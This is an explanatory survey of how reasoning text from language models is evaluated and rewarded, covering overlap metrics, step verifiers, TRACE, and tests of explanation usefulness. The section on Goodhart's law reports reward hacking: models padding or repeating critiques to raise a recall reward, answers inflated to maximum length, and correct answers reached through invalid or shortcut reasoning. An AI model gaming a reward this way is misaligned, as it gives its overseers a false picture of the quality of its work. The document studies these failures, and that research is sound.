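*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) contains a more direct test. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions. One version was rewarded only for correct answers, while another was also rewarded for the Jaccard index between the words of its reasoning and those of a reference chain by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting model answered 64.98% of the test questions correctly.

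| Training questions | Correct answer only | Correct answer plus word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 68.03% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 65.74% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 65.77% |

Adding the overlap reward lowered accuracy at all three sizes. The gap in the last row is about four standard errors with 3,675 test questions, but the other two gaps are small enough to be noise. Results also vary between runs, since doubling the data from 5,000 to 10,000 questions made both versions worse.

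The researchers blame the overlap reward for encouraging imitation of style, but they did not measure style. The training loop is another possible explanation. Their listed settings sample only two responses per question, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in reward. When both responses are correct, a reward for correctness gives no signal. With the overlap term added, whichever response happens to share slightly more words with the reference gets the full +1 advantage, which could add a lot of noise to training.

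In the same experiments, a narrower kind of word matching worked much better. Each question comes from a chain of facts in a medical database, such as a link between a disease and a drug. The reward is based on what share of the words in that chain's names appear in the model's reasoning. A model trained only to imitate reference solutions scored 70.86%. Further training with this reward alone raised the score to 79.29%, about the same as training with a reward for correct answers alone (79.46%). Combining the name-matching reward with a heavy penalty for wrong answers gave 82.20%.

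This is evidence for one kind of overlap reward, which ignores the reference's phrasing and counts only words that identify the facts. However, the correct answer is probably among those words, which would explain part of the gain. The results are also erratic. Combining name matching with an ordinary reward for correct answers gave only 68.03%, less than imitation alone.

### ROUGE, BERTScore and a trained alternative

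BLEU is particularly unreliable for short answers. *Med-U1* (2025) trained a medical model and found that BLEU gave a bare ratio a score of 0.01 because the reference stated the same ratio in a full sentence. The paper switched to exact matching, with ROUGE-L as a softer supplement.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on explanations from ELI5 and two sets of general instructions, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore or PrefBERT as the reward. PrefBERT is a small network that reads a reference and a candidate together and predicts how a rater would score the candidate from 1 to 5. They had trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. For a fourth version, they used a reward model that does not read the reference and has 3 billion parameters, 20 times as many as PrefBERT.

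| Reward | Rating by GPT-4 | Rating by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| No reward, imitation of references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

At this size, training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore slightly lowered GPT-4's ratings and slightly raised people's. The same rewards made a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, much worse. GPT-4 rated it 3.21 before training, 2.62 after training with ROUGE-L, 2.47 with BERTScore and 3.74 with PrefBERT.

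Four of the study's own authors provided the human ratings, which cover 150 prompts. One of PrefBERT's reported ratings must be wrong, because its overall average (3.36) is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.50 to 3.60). Its real lead may therefore be larger. Some of that lead is probably due to formatting, because 81% of its answers used headings, lists or similar markup, compared with 29% for the starting model.

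The last row of the table suggests why these results differ from BLEUBERI's. Imitating the references made the model far worse, so the references were evidently poorer than what it could already write. They included casual Reddit answers and the output of an older OpenAI model. BLEUBERI started from models with little or no training in following instructions, and its references were better than those models' own answers. An overlap reward makes a model's output more like the references, which helps only if the references are better than what the model already writes.

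PrefBERT still helped as a training reward, even though it used the same references. It had learned from ratings which differences from a reference matter to people, so weak references affected it less.

### When optimizing BERTScore changes nothing

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a short text, and a second model has to reconstruct that text from a vector the first one computed. The original text is the only right answer, so low-quality references can't explain the paper's results. BERTScore against the original looks like a natural reward for this task.

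They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the second model to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. To measure content, they had another model answer two questions from the reconstruction alone, one about the gist of the text and one about a detail. A judge model then checked the answers against the original. These content scores could also serve as rewards.

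| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Optimizing BERTScore barely changed it and slightly lowered both content scores. These drops are too small to be meaningful. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main training with five random seeds, the gain in gist had a standard deviation of 0.010, larger than the drop of 0.007. Since BERTScore didn't rise, the run also can't show how raising it would affect content.

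In the last two rows, rewarding content improved both content scores a good deal while BERTScore fell, so a developer who watched only BERTScore would have discarded the better models. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same judge model supplied the rewards and the final scores. But the gist reward also improved answers about details, which it did not reward.

### Goodhart's law and gaming

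Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect can be mild or serious.

Selecting texts by a score that correlates imperfectly with quality still helps, but quality rises less than the score does. If the score and true quality are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a text that scores k standard deviations above average has an expected quality only ρ × k standard deviations above average. BERTScore's overall correlation with human ratings in e-ViL was about 0.29. With that value for ρ, a text two standard deviations above average on BERTScore would have an expected quality about 0.6 standard deviations above average.

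The problem becomes serious when training produces texts unlike any in the study that validated the metric. The correlation with quality found in that study then no longer applies, and quality can fall while the score rises. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for recall, the share of a human critique's points that it covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, so its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. After the researchers switched the reward to F1, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training. A language model judged the similarity in these runs, so the results don't show that BLEU would fail in the same way. BLEU clips repeated matches and divides by the candidate's length, which keeps padding and repetition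 from raising the score. The original recall form of ROUGE doesn't penalize padding.

Learned rewards can also be gamed. Training with the reward model in the PrefBERT comparison drove answers to the maximum length of 1,024 tokens by step 60. GPT-4 rated the long answers highly, but people rated them well below the starting model's answers.

The evidence on BLEU and BERTScore is thinner. Chang and colleagues found that the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!". The model is unlikely to have learned this for the reward, since the word appears in under 1% of the references and could hardly have raised BLEU. Chang and colleagues think the training amplified a habit the model already had. In Li and colleagues' experiment, BERTScore rose by 0.25 during training while GPT-4's ratings slipped. They call that rise minimal, though it is large for a metric whose raw values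 fall in a narrow band. The result is consistent with the model gaming the metric, but also with it faithfully imitating poor references.

Training a model on overlap with reference chains may teach it to write reasoning that resembles a proof but isn't one. This is still a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because a single wrong word can ruin an argument while lowering its score by only two points out of 100, as in the magnet question. The medical experiment comes closest to testing the conjecture, but it measured only final answers, which can be right for bad reasons. Researchers still use such rewards. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), for example, rewards a model for reasoning steps whose vectors resemble those of a reference, as well as for the correct answer. To find out whether training makes the steps better or worse, someone would have to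 check them before and after.

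## Checking the steps instead of comparing the wording

Step verification judges each step of a reasoning chain correct or incorrect. It doesn't need a reference text, so a sound argument isn't marked down for unfamiliar wording. It also locates the mistake, and Nwadike and colleagues argue that final-answer accuracy gives little help with that. ROSCOE and ReCEval already scored chains step by step, mostly with embeddings and small inference models. Newer work relies on people, large language models and programs.

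### From single steps to a verdict

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example of a chain that looks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A verifier begins by splitting the chain into steps:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), this equals cos(−28°).
4. Since cosine is an even function, this equals cos 28°.

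The third step is wrong, because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. The chain ends with a wrong answer (the right one is 152).

The verifier also has to decide whether each step may rely on the ones before it. If the fourth step follows from a false third step, it is correct when the verifier takes the third for granted, but it is still part of a failed solution. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the first error, since it is unclear whether later steps that build on a false one should count as correct.

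People and programs usually give each step a plain verdict, while trained models often give it a score between 0 and 1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as correct if no step scores that low.

Finally, the verifier combines the judgments. The strictest rule accepts a chain only if every step is correct. With numerical scores, researchers often use the minimum or the product, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses one or the other depending on the type of model. An average can hide a fatal error, as these made-up scores show:

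| Chain | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 0.98, one at 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ten steps at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Forty steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The first chain has a higher average score than the second, even though it contains a step that is almost certainly wrong and every step in the second is probably right. The minimum and the product both rank the second chain higher. If the scores are independent probabilities, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. It falls as chains get longer, even when every step has a high score. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it can be wrong because of a single misjudged step.

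The division of a chain into steps is partly arbitrary. Lee and Hockenmaier note that simple rules, such as starting a new step at every sentence or blank line, can give steps of inconsistent size. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks and removed the few solutions whose final answer changed. The choice of division affects averaged scores most. If one step in a ten-step chain is wrong, 90% of the steps are correct, but merging neighbouring steps into pairs lowers the figure to 80%. If a chain passes only when every step is correct, the result is the same either way, although larger steps locate the error less precisely.

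### The Rex arguments again

Suppose the task is to prove that Rex is a mammal, given that all dogs are mammals and that Rex is a dog. A fallacious proof might read "All dogs are mammals. Rex is a mammal. So Rex is a dog." A verifier that lets every step use the whole problem would accept all three sentences, because the first and last are given and the second follows from them.

The error is in the word "so", which presents the last sentence as a consequence of the two before it, although it doesn't follow from them. A verifier that tests this inference will reject the step. Verification therefore has to check the stated inference, not just whether each sentence is true or derivable.

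The proof by contradiction passes. "Suppose Rex were no mammal" is an assumption, which a proof may make freely. "Rex would be no dog" follows from that assumption and the problem's premise that every dog is a mammal. "But he is" repeats another premise and contradicts the previous step, so the assumption must be false. A careless verifier could still mistake the opening assumption for a claim and mark it false.

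If every step has to be correct, the proof passes and the fallacy fails, even though the fallacy scores higher on BLEU and ROUGE. Averaging the step scores instead would give the fallacy two-thirds of full marks.

### People and models as verifiers

Early step labels came from people. The 2023 dataset PRM800K contains human judgments of the steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. According to Zheng and colleagues, it prompted much of the later research on process reward models, networks trained to score steps.

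ProcessBench, which followed in 2024, tests whether verifiers can identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level.

Labelling the solutions was hard even for experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics. They hesitated when unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to consult. Three experts judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the faulty solutions that remained from Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level set with the most hidden errors, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. The remaining solutions therefore tend to be clearer cases, and verifiers will probably do worse on unfiltered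 ones.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the verifier locates the first error in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, compared their own verifier with earlier ones:

| Verifier | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four sets |
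|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |

The best verifier in the table, OpenAI's o1-mini, had no special training for this task. It dates from 2024, and current models would probably score higher.

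Math-Shepherd did worst, probably in part because its training labels measure a step's utility, meaning how often solutions that continue from that step reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that models trained on utility labels judge validity significantly worse than models trained on validity labels, even when both start from the same network.

Errors tend to occur early in a solution, so a verifier might score well by guessing typical positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested this with two small models on faulty solutions only. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B located 52.0% of first errors, while guessing by position could reach at most 19.3%. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the figures were 33.0% and 22.5%. Even this small model did more than guess by position, but its advantage was modest on the harder problems.

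A related benchmark, VisualProcessBench, covers problems with images and has 26,950 human-labelled steps. The best verifier in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reached an F1 of 62.23 on it. That F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

### Deliberate false starts

Backtracking is a problem for verifiers as well as for ROSCOE's contradiction scores. A verifier that reads only up to the current step may report an abandoned idea as the first error, even if a later step corrects it.

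Zhang and colleagues therefore let GPRM read later steps, along with its own judgments of earlier ones. In their analysis, a verifier without access to later steps correctly located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Access to later steps reduced the share of cases with the wrong step flagged to 15.7%. They attribute this mainly to exploratory detours, but later steps could also help in other ways, such as when an impossible result reveals an earlier mistake.

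Reading ahead seems to help only slightly on ProcessBench. GPRM-14B scores 1.5 points higher than GenPRM-7B, a model half its size that does not read ahead, and the 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM ties with GenPRM at 74.3. The benchmark may not be a good test of this ability, since its solutions average only five to nine steps. For long exploratory chains, it might be better to judge only the steps that the final answer depends on, but this requires identifying those steps first.

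### A program that checks grade-school solutions

If a problem has a known structure, a program can judge the steps without the disagreements of experts or the errors of models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school problems, each with a graph showing which quantities depend on which others.

One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has, counting those of its manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference chain has five steps:

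1. Ilea (a part of the gut) per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh, 3 more than w: A = 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee, the same number as A: Q = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

The program checks that a chain defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities in the graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the chain ends with the quantity the problem asks for. If a chain computed m as A + w instead of Q + w, the text would differ from the reference by one letter, and every number would stay the same because A and Q are both 21. The program would still reject the chain, because the number of organs in one manatee doesn't depend on the number of manatees in a marsh.

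Puduppully and colleagues trained small, 124-million-parameter models on correct reasoning chains for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with valid chains, share of all problems | 98.3% | 77.0% | 39.7% |
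| Correct answers with invalid chains | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| As a share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Program could not parse the chain | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| Faulty use of names or order | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Well formed, but inconsistent with the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On problems of the longest length the models had trained on, a correct answer almost always came with a valid chain of reasoning, but at 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid chain. Doubling the training hardly changed this.

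The 31.6% includes 352 chains that the program could not parse, some of which may contain sound reasoning in a broken format. The 384 chains in the last row are clearer failures because they conflict with the problem, even though they look like proper solutions and their arithmetic is correct. They accompany 16% of the correct answers at this length.

These answers were still correct partly because the arithmetic was artificial. In 234 of the 384 chains, a step used a wrong quantity but still had the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. Both are more likely when every number lies between 0 and 22, so in ordinary arithmetic more of these chains would probably have led to wrong answers.

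The program is also too lenient because it doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies. At 23 operations, 109 of the chains it accepted led to wrong answers.

In a further experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the contents of the first 10% of sentences in each training chain into one unreadable block. A model trained on these chains learned to write such a block followed by normal steps, so none of its chains passed the check. It still answered 83.9% of the 20-operation problems correctly, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on intact chains. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 74.9%, while a model that wrote no chain scored 24.7%.

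Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a chain can help a model compute an answer without being a valid derivation of it. The scrambled blocks still contain the right names and numbers, which may be why they helped. Chains from unrelated problems did not help. A model trained on them correctly answered 81.7% of problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for the model without chains.

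The experiments show that improved accuracy does not establish that the reasoning chains are valid. They do not measure faithfulness, and the percentages may not apply to current systems because the models tested are tiny.

### LeanSide: checking students' proofs

Ordinary proofs don't come with a dependency graph, so someone or something has to translate them before a program can check them. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for undergraduates in a linear algebra course. Language models split a student's proof into its smallest claims, translate each one into Lean, the proof assistant used in ShadowBench, and try to prove it. If every claim passes, the system checks whether the claims together prove the theorem. It then translates Lean's output back into English.

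Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions, and experts also judged the proofs. LeanSide rarely accepted a faulty or incomplete proof. But of the 56 proofs that the experts considered fully correct, it reported an error in 11 and marked another 4 as incomplete.

LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or 4%. The proofs averaged about eight steps, and if such mistakes were independent, a correct eight-step proof would have a 27% chance of at least one false rejection. For any verifier that requires every step to pass, a small error rate for steps becomes a much larger one for chains.

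Most false rejections had one of two causes. Some students used an unusual strategy or a true claim that no expected solution needed, and the system lacked the small auxiliary theorems to prove their steps. Others left out details that a human reader would take for granted, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

The experts found that the Lean version misrepresented incorrect steps more often (22 of 117) than correct ones (18 of 1,038). In 12 cases, LeanSide had silently corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer match. Lean won't accept such a statement even as a claim to be proved, so the language model kept revising it until Lean did, which removed the error. This is a serious fault in a verifier, because it hides the errors the verifier should find. LeanSide partly makes up for it by showing students its interpretation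 of each step. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations.

A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The experts judged that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps explained the mistake in an understandable way. Lean's messages often concerned much finer details than the student was considering.

Formal checking also covers only a few domains. For its 14 questions, LeanSide needed a library of auxiliary theorems that researchers had to review. Guo and colleagues mention formal checking of tax, legal and medical reasoning, but an explanation of why a girl in a photograph looks happy seems hard to formalize. Realistically, either people or language models have to check such texts.

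### Correct steps that miss the point

A chain of valid steps can still include some that the answer doesn't need. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on chains that computed every quantity in the problem, it computed an average of 2.45 unnecessary quantities on problems with 15 operations. Their validity check does not penalize these additions. Relevance therefore needs a separate test, such as ReCEval's measure of whether a step makes the answer more probable.

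Even a relevant step can belong to a method that the problem was meant to rule out. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula instead of deriving it. They note that each step of such a solution may be valid, so checking for faulty steps can miss it.

A panel of language models flagged these shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems, and 37.4% for problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. On the two harder levels, the share of correct answers that relied on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak comparison.

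These figures depend on an unreliable judge. On solutions that experts had labelled, the panel's labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time. The panel found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported, but about 35% of the labelled solutions were shortcuts. If its error rates were the same everywhere, the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts wherever the true share was below about 30%. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged hardly any of the easy solutions, but the low figures for some models may still be too high.

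A shortcut can be valid reasoning. One problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Yet a number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves the answer is correct. The solution is still poor evidence of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

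In other cases the reasoning does fall short. A model may recall a plausible compound and check that it fits some of the data without ruling out alternatives. If the compound is then presented as identified, a strict verifier should reject that last inference. But if it is presented as a guess, no step is false, and only a rule about what counts as a solution can exclude the answer.

Asking models to avoid shortcuts, and letting them decline to answer, lowered accuracy on the harder problems from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that the panel considered both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy had apparently come from shortcuts.

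### TRACE: scoring the structure of an argument

Judging steps is expensive, and some researchers have looked for cheaper signs of good reasoning. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score how a chain is built, without checking whether its steps are right. A small network labels each sentence with one or more roles. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: claim, evidence, warrant (the link from evidence to claim), backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, describe a writer's checks on their own thinking. The score is

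TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

where V is the average, over all sentences, of how closely each sentence's roles match a list of approved roles and combinations. Going from evidence to a claim is a good transition, and going from one expression of doubt to another is a bad one.

Across 273 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the average TRACE score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, compared with 0.22 for perplexity and −0.15 for text length. Kim and Yang chose the lists of good and bad transitions by trying many versions and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, which probably inflates the 0.74 figure. They also had GPT-4.1 judge pairs of single answers. It preferred the answer with the higher TRACE score in 64% of mathematics pairs, 56% of coding pairs and 50% of creative-writing pairs.

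Like overlap metrics, TRACE can give a high score to a text that is wrong. One chemistry question is about how oxygen behaves in acidic and basic solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly worked out from the voltages that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solution. It then assumed that acid speeds up oxygen's reactions, supported this with a general principle about protons, and chose the wrong answer. Its reasoning chain got a TRACE score of 0.86 because the false premise was in the right place in a well-structured argument.

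The Rex fallacy would score even higher. If the network labelled the fallacy's three sentences as evidence, evidence and claim, V would be 1 and C would be 0.75, for a score of 0.93. The reference has the same structure and would get the same score, whereas BLEU scored the fallacy below an exact copy of the reference.

Kim and Yang also used TRACE as a training reward. When TRACE was the only reward, a small model's reasoning collapsed to a single claim with minimal evidence. With an added reward for length, the model wrote well-structured but factually irrelevant text. TRACE was useful only when combined with a reward for correct answers. That combination raised accuracy on GSM8K to 84.7%, compared with 77.9% for training with the correctness and length rewards alone.

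## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

A reasoning text can pass every check on its steps and still be useless to its reader. To measure whether it helps, some researchers test whether people who read it get better at solving the problem, and others test whether they get better at predicting what the model will do. A student mostly cares about solving the problem, but a hospital that wants to rely on a model also needs to know what it will do with the next patient, and a medically sound explanation may not reveal that.

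### Do people answer better after reading an explanation?

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had crowdworkers answer questions before and after reading a model's explanation. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. Five people answered each question. An explanation was "useful" if their majority answer changed from wrong to right after they read it, "not useful" if the majority answer was wrong afterwards, and "unsure" if it was right both times, because people may have known the answer already.

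Only 18% of the explanations for StrategyQA and 15% of those for OBQA were useful. The table gives the StrategyQA results for the three models that wrote the explanations. The last column adds the useful and unsure shares.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | People right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
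| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 55.9% |

The 18% understates how useful the explanations were, because an explanation could not count as useful when people already knew the answer. The majority was wrong at first on at most 53% of the items, so people corrected at least a third of their initial mistakes after reading. On yes/no questions, some of these corrections were probably luck. The "not useful" category is also hard to interpret because it combines people who stayed wrong with people who switched from the right answer to a wrong one after reading, which is a much worse result.

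A model's accuracy poorly predicted how much its explanations helped readers. T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models but wrote the least helpful explanations, and its readers did worse than the model did. GPT-3's readers did better than GPT-3, so they can't simply have copied the answers its explanations implied.

Similarity to the human-written reference was no better a guide to usefulness. Joshi and colleagues computed the BERTScore of each explanation against its reference. They then used the correlation ratio, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1, to measure how strongly the scores depended on the three categories. It was 0.041 for StrategyQA and 0.055 for OBQA. Squaring the ratio gives the share of the variance in BERTScore that the categories account for, which is less than half a percent in both cases. The test is a little unfair to BERTScore, since nobody can tell from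 an explanation's text what people knew before they read it. But a metric that tracked usefulness should at least have given lower scores to explanations that left people with the wrong answer.

### GEN-U: does the explanation help with similar questions?

A useful explanation should also help with related questions. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3 write three kinds of new questions for StrategyQA, and people checked them:

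| Kind | Original question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | Was Iggy Pop named after his father? | Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father? |
| Counterfactual (the answer flips) | Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land? | Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land? |
| Similar reasoning | Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health? | Can oranges be bad for health? |

Other crowdworkers answered the new questions before and after seeing the explanation for the original question. Explanations in the useful category made their answers more accurate, while those in the not-useful category often made them less accurate.

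GEN-U automates this test by replacing the people with a small language model, T5-base. Each new question gets a score:

- 1 if the model answers correctly only with the explanation
- 0 if it answers correctly both with and without the explanation
- −1 if it answers wrongly with the explanation

GEN-U is the most common of these values. Computing it requires new questions with known answers but no reference explanation.

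Joshi and colleagues measured how well GEN-U predicts human usefulness with Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one category that disappears when another is known. GEN-U scored 0.227, compared with 0.035 for whether the model had answered the original question correctly, which makes it a better predictor but still a weak one. They also report 0.041 for BERTScore, but that is a correlation ratio and not on the same scale.

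They then trained T5-Large with GEN-U as the reward. The share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, the share of not-useful ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test set has only about 460 questions, so the gain in useful explanations amounts to about nine questions and could easily be chance.

### When a text helps by giving the answer away

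People can also answer correctly because the explanation tells them the answer, which researchers call answer leakage. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) showed people the human-written explanations in CoS-E and ECQA with the five answer options but without the question. They still picked the right answer for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA ones.

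Leakage isn't always a fault, since an explanation of an answer usually has to mention it. One question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country one can get a great cup of coffee. The explanation, that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, gives the answer away but also gives a reason for it. The problem is explanations that do nothing else. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand:

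| | Gives the answer away | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

One explanation of why a cheap book would be found in a discount store consists only of the words "discount shop retail shop". A test that only counts correct answers would score this as highly as an explanation of why discount stores sell books cheaply.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to measure only the new information in an explanation. They start with an empty explanation, which merely combines the question and the answer into a sentence. For the question of where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One network estimates the probability of the answer from this sentence alone, and another estimates it from the sentence plus the real explanation:

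REV = log P(answer | explanation and empty sentence) − log P(answer | empty sentence)

Suppose "refrigerator" has a probability of 0.5 after the empty sentence, and an explanation that cold slows decay raises it to 0.9. REV is then log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. An explanation that only repeats the empty sentence should score near zero, and one that supports a different answer should score below zero. The formula resembles the informativeness score in ReCEval, but the empty sentence already contains the answer, so an explanation should gain little by revealing it.

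On 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters. Two older scores, LAS and RQ, compare a network's accuracy with and without the explanation. They ranked two of the sources in the wrong order and gave high scores to the empty sentences.

REV has a ceiling that makes some datasets look worse than others. A log probability can't be above zero, so REV can't exceed −log P(answer | empty sentence). In natural language inference, an empty sentence such as "P implies H" already states the label and leaves little room for improvement. This may partly explain why even the human explanations in e-SNLI average only 0.08, compared with 0.79 in ECQA. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low score to the templates among the e-SNLI explanations, which probably also contribute.

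REV also doesn't measure whether the explanation is true or the answer is right. GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of commonsense questions correctly, and LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59%. But LaMDA's explanations had a slightly higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with GPT-3's 0.92.

### Can weaker models use stronger models' reasoning?

Developers now use small, cheap models to monitor the reasoning of large ones and also train small models on that reasoning, so many readers of reasoning text are models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weak models can use it. They collected 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 open models on mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school admission puzzles (LSAT).

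Roytburg and colleagues cut off each strong model's reasoning chains at various points, gave the beginnings to two weak models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, and had them finish the problems. A strong model's transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cutoff points. The test used only problems that all 12 strong models had solved, so a low score can't be due to a wrong answer in the chain.

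GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 models at 81% but ranked 11th in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. They conclude that the best-performing models write reasoning that is hard for weak models to use, though I would put this less strongly.

Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy at 70%, but came first and third in transfer utility. Across all 12 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

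Chain length and answer leakage don't explain the ranking well. Longer chains had higher transfer utility (correlation 0.68), but adjusting for length left the ranking broadly similar (correlation 0.73 with the original). Leakage could also raise the score, because a weak model can copy an answer that appears early in the chain. But when Roytburg and colleagues used only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appears, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original.

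In some subjects, transfer utility also predicted how well a weak model could judge whether a complete chain was correct. On MATH, it correlated with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of flagged chains that were really wrong, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural errors. On GPQA, the relationship with precision for planted errors disappeared after the adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lack the scientific knowledge to check such reasoning, regardless of its source.

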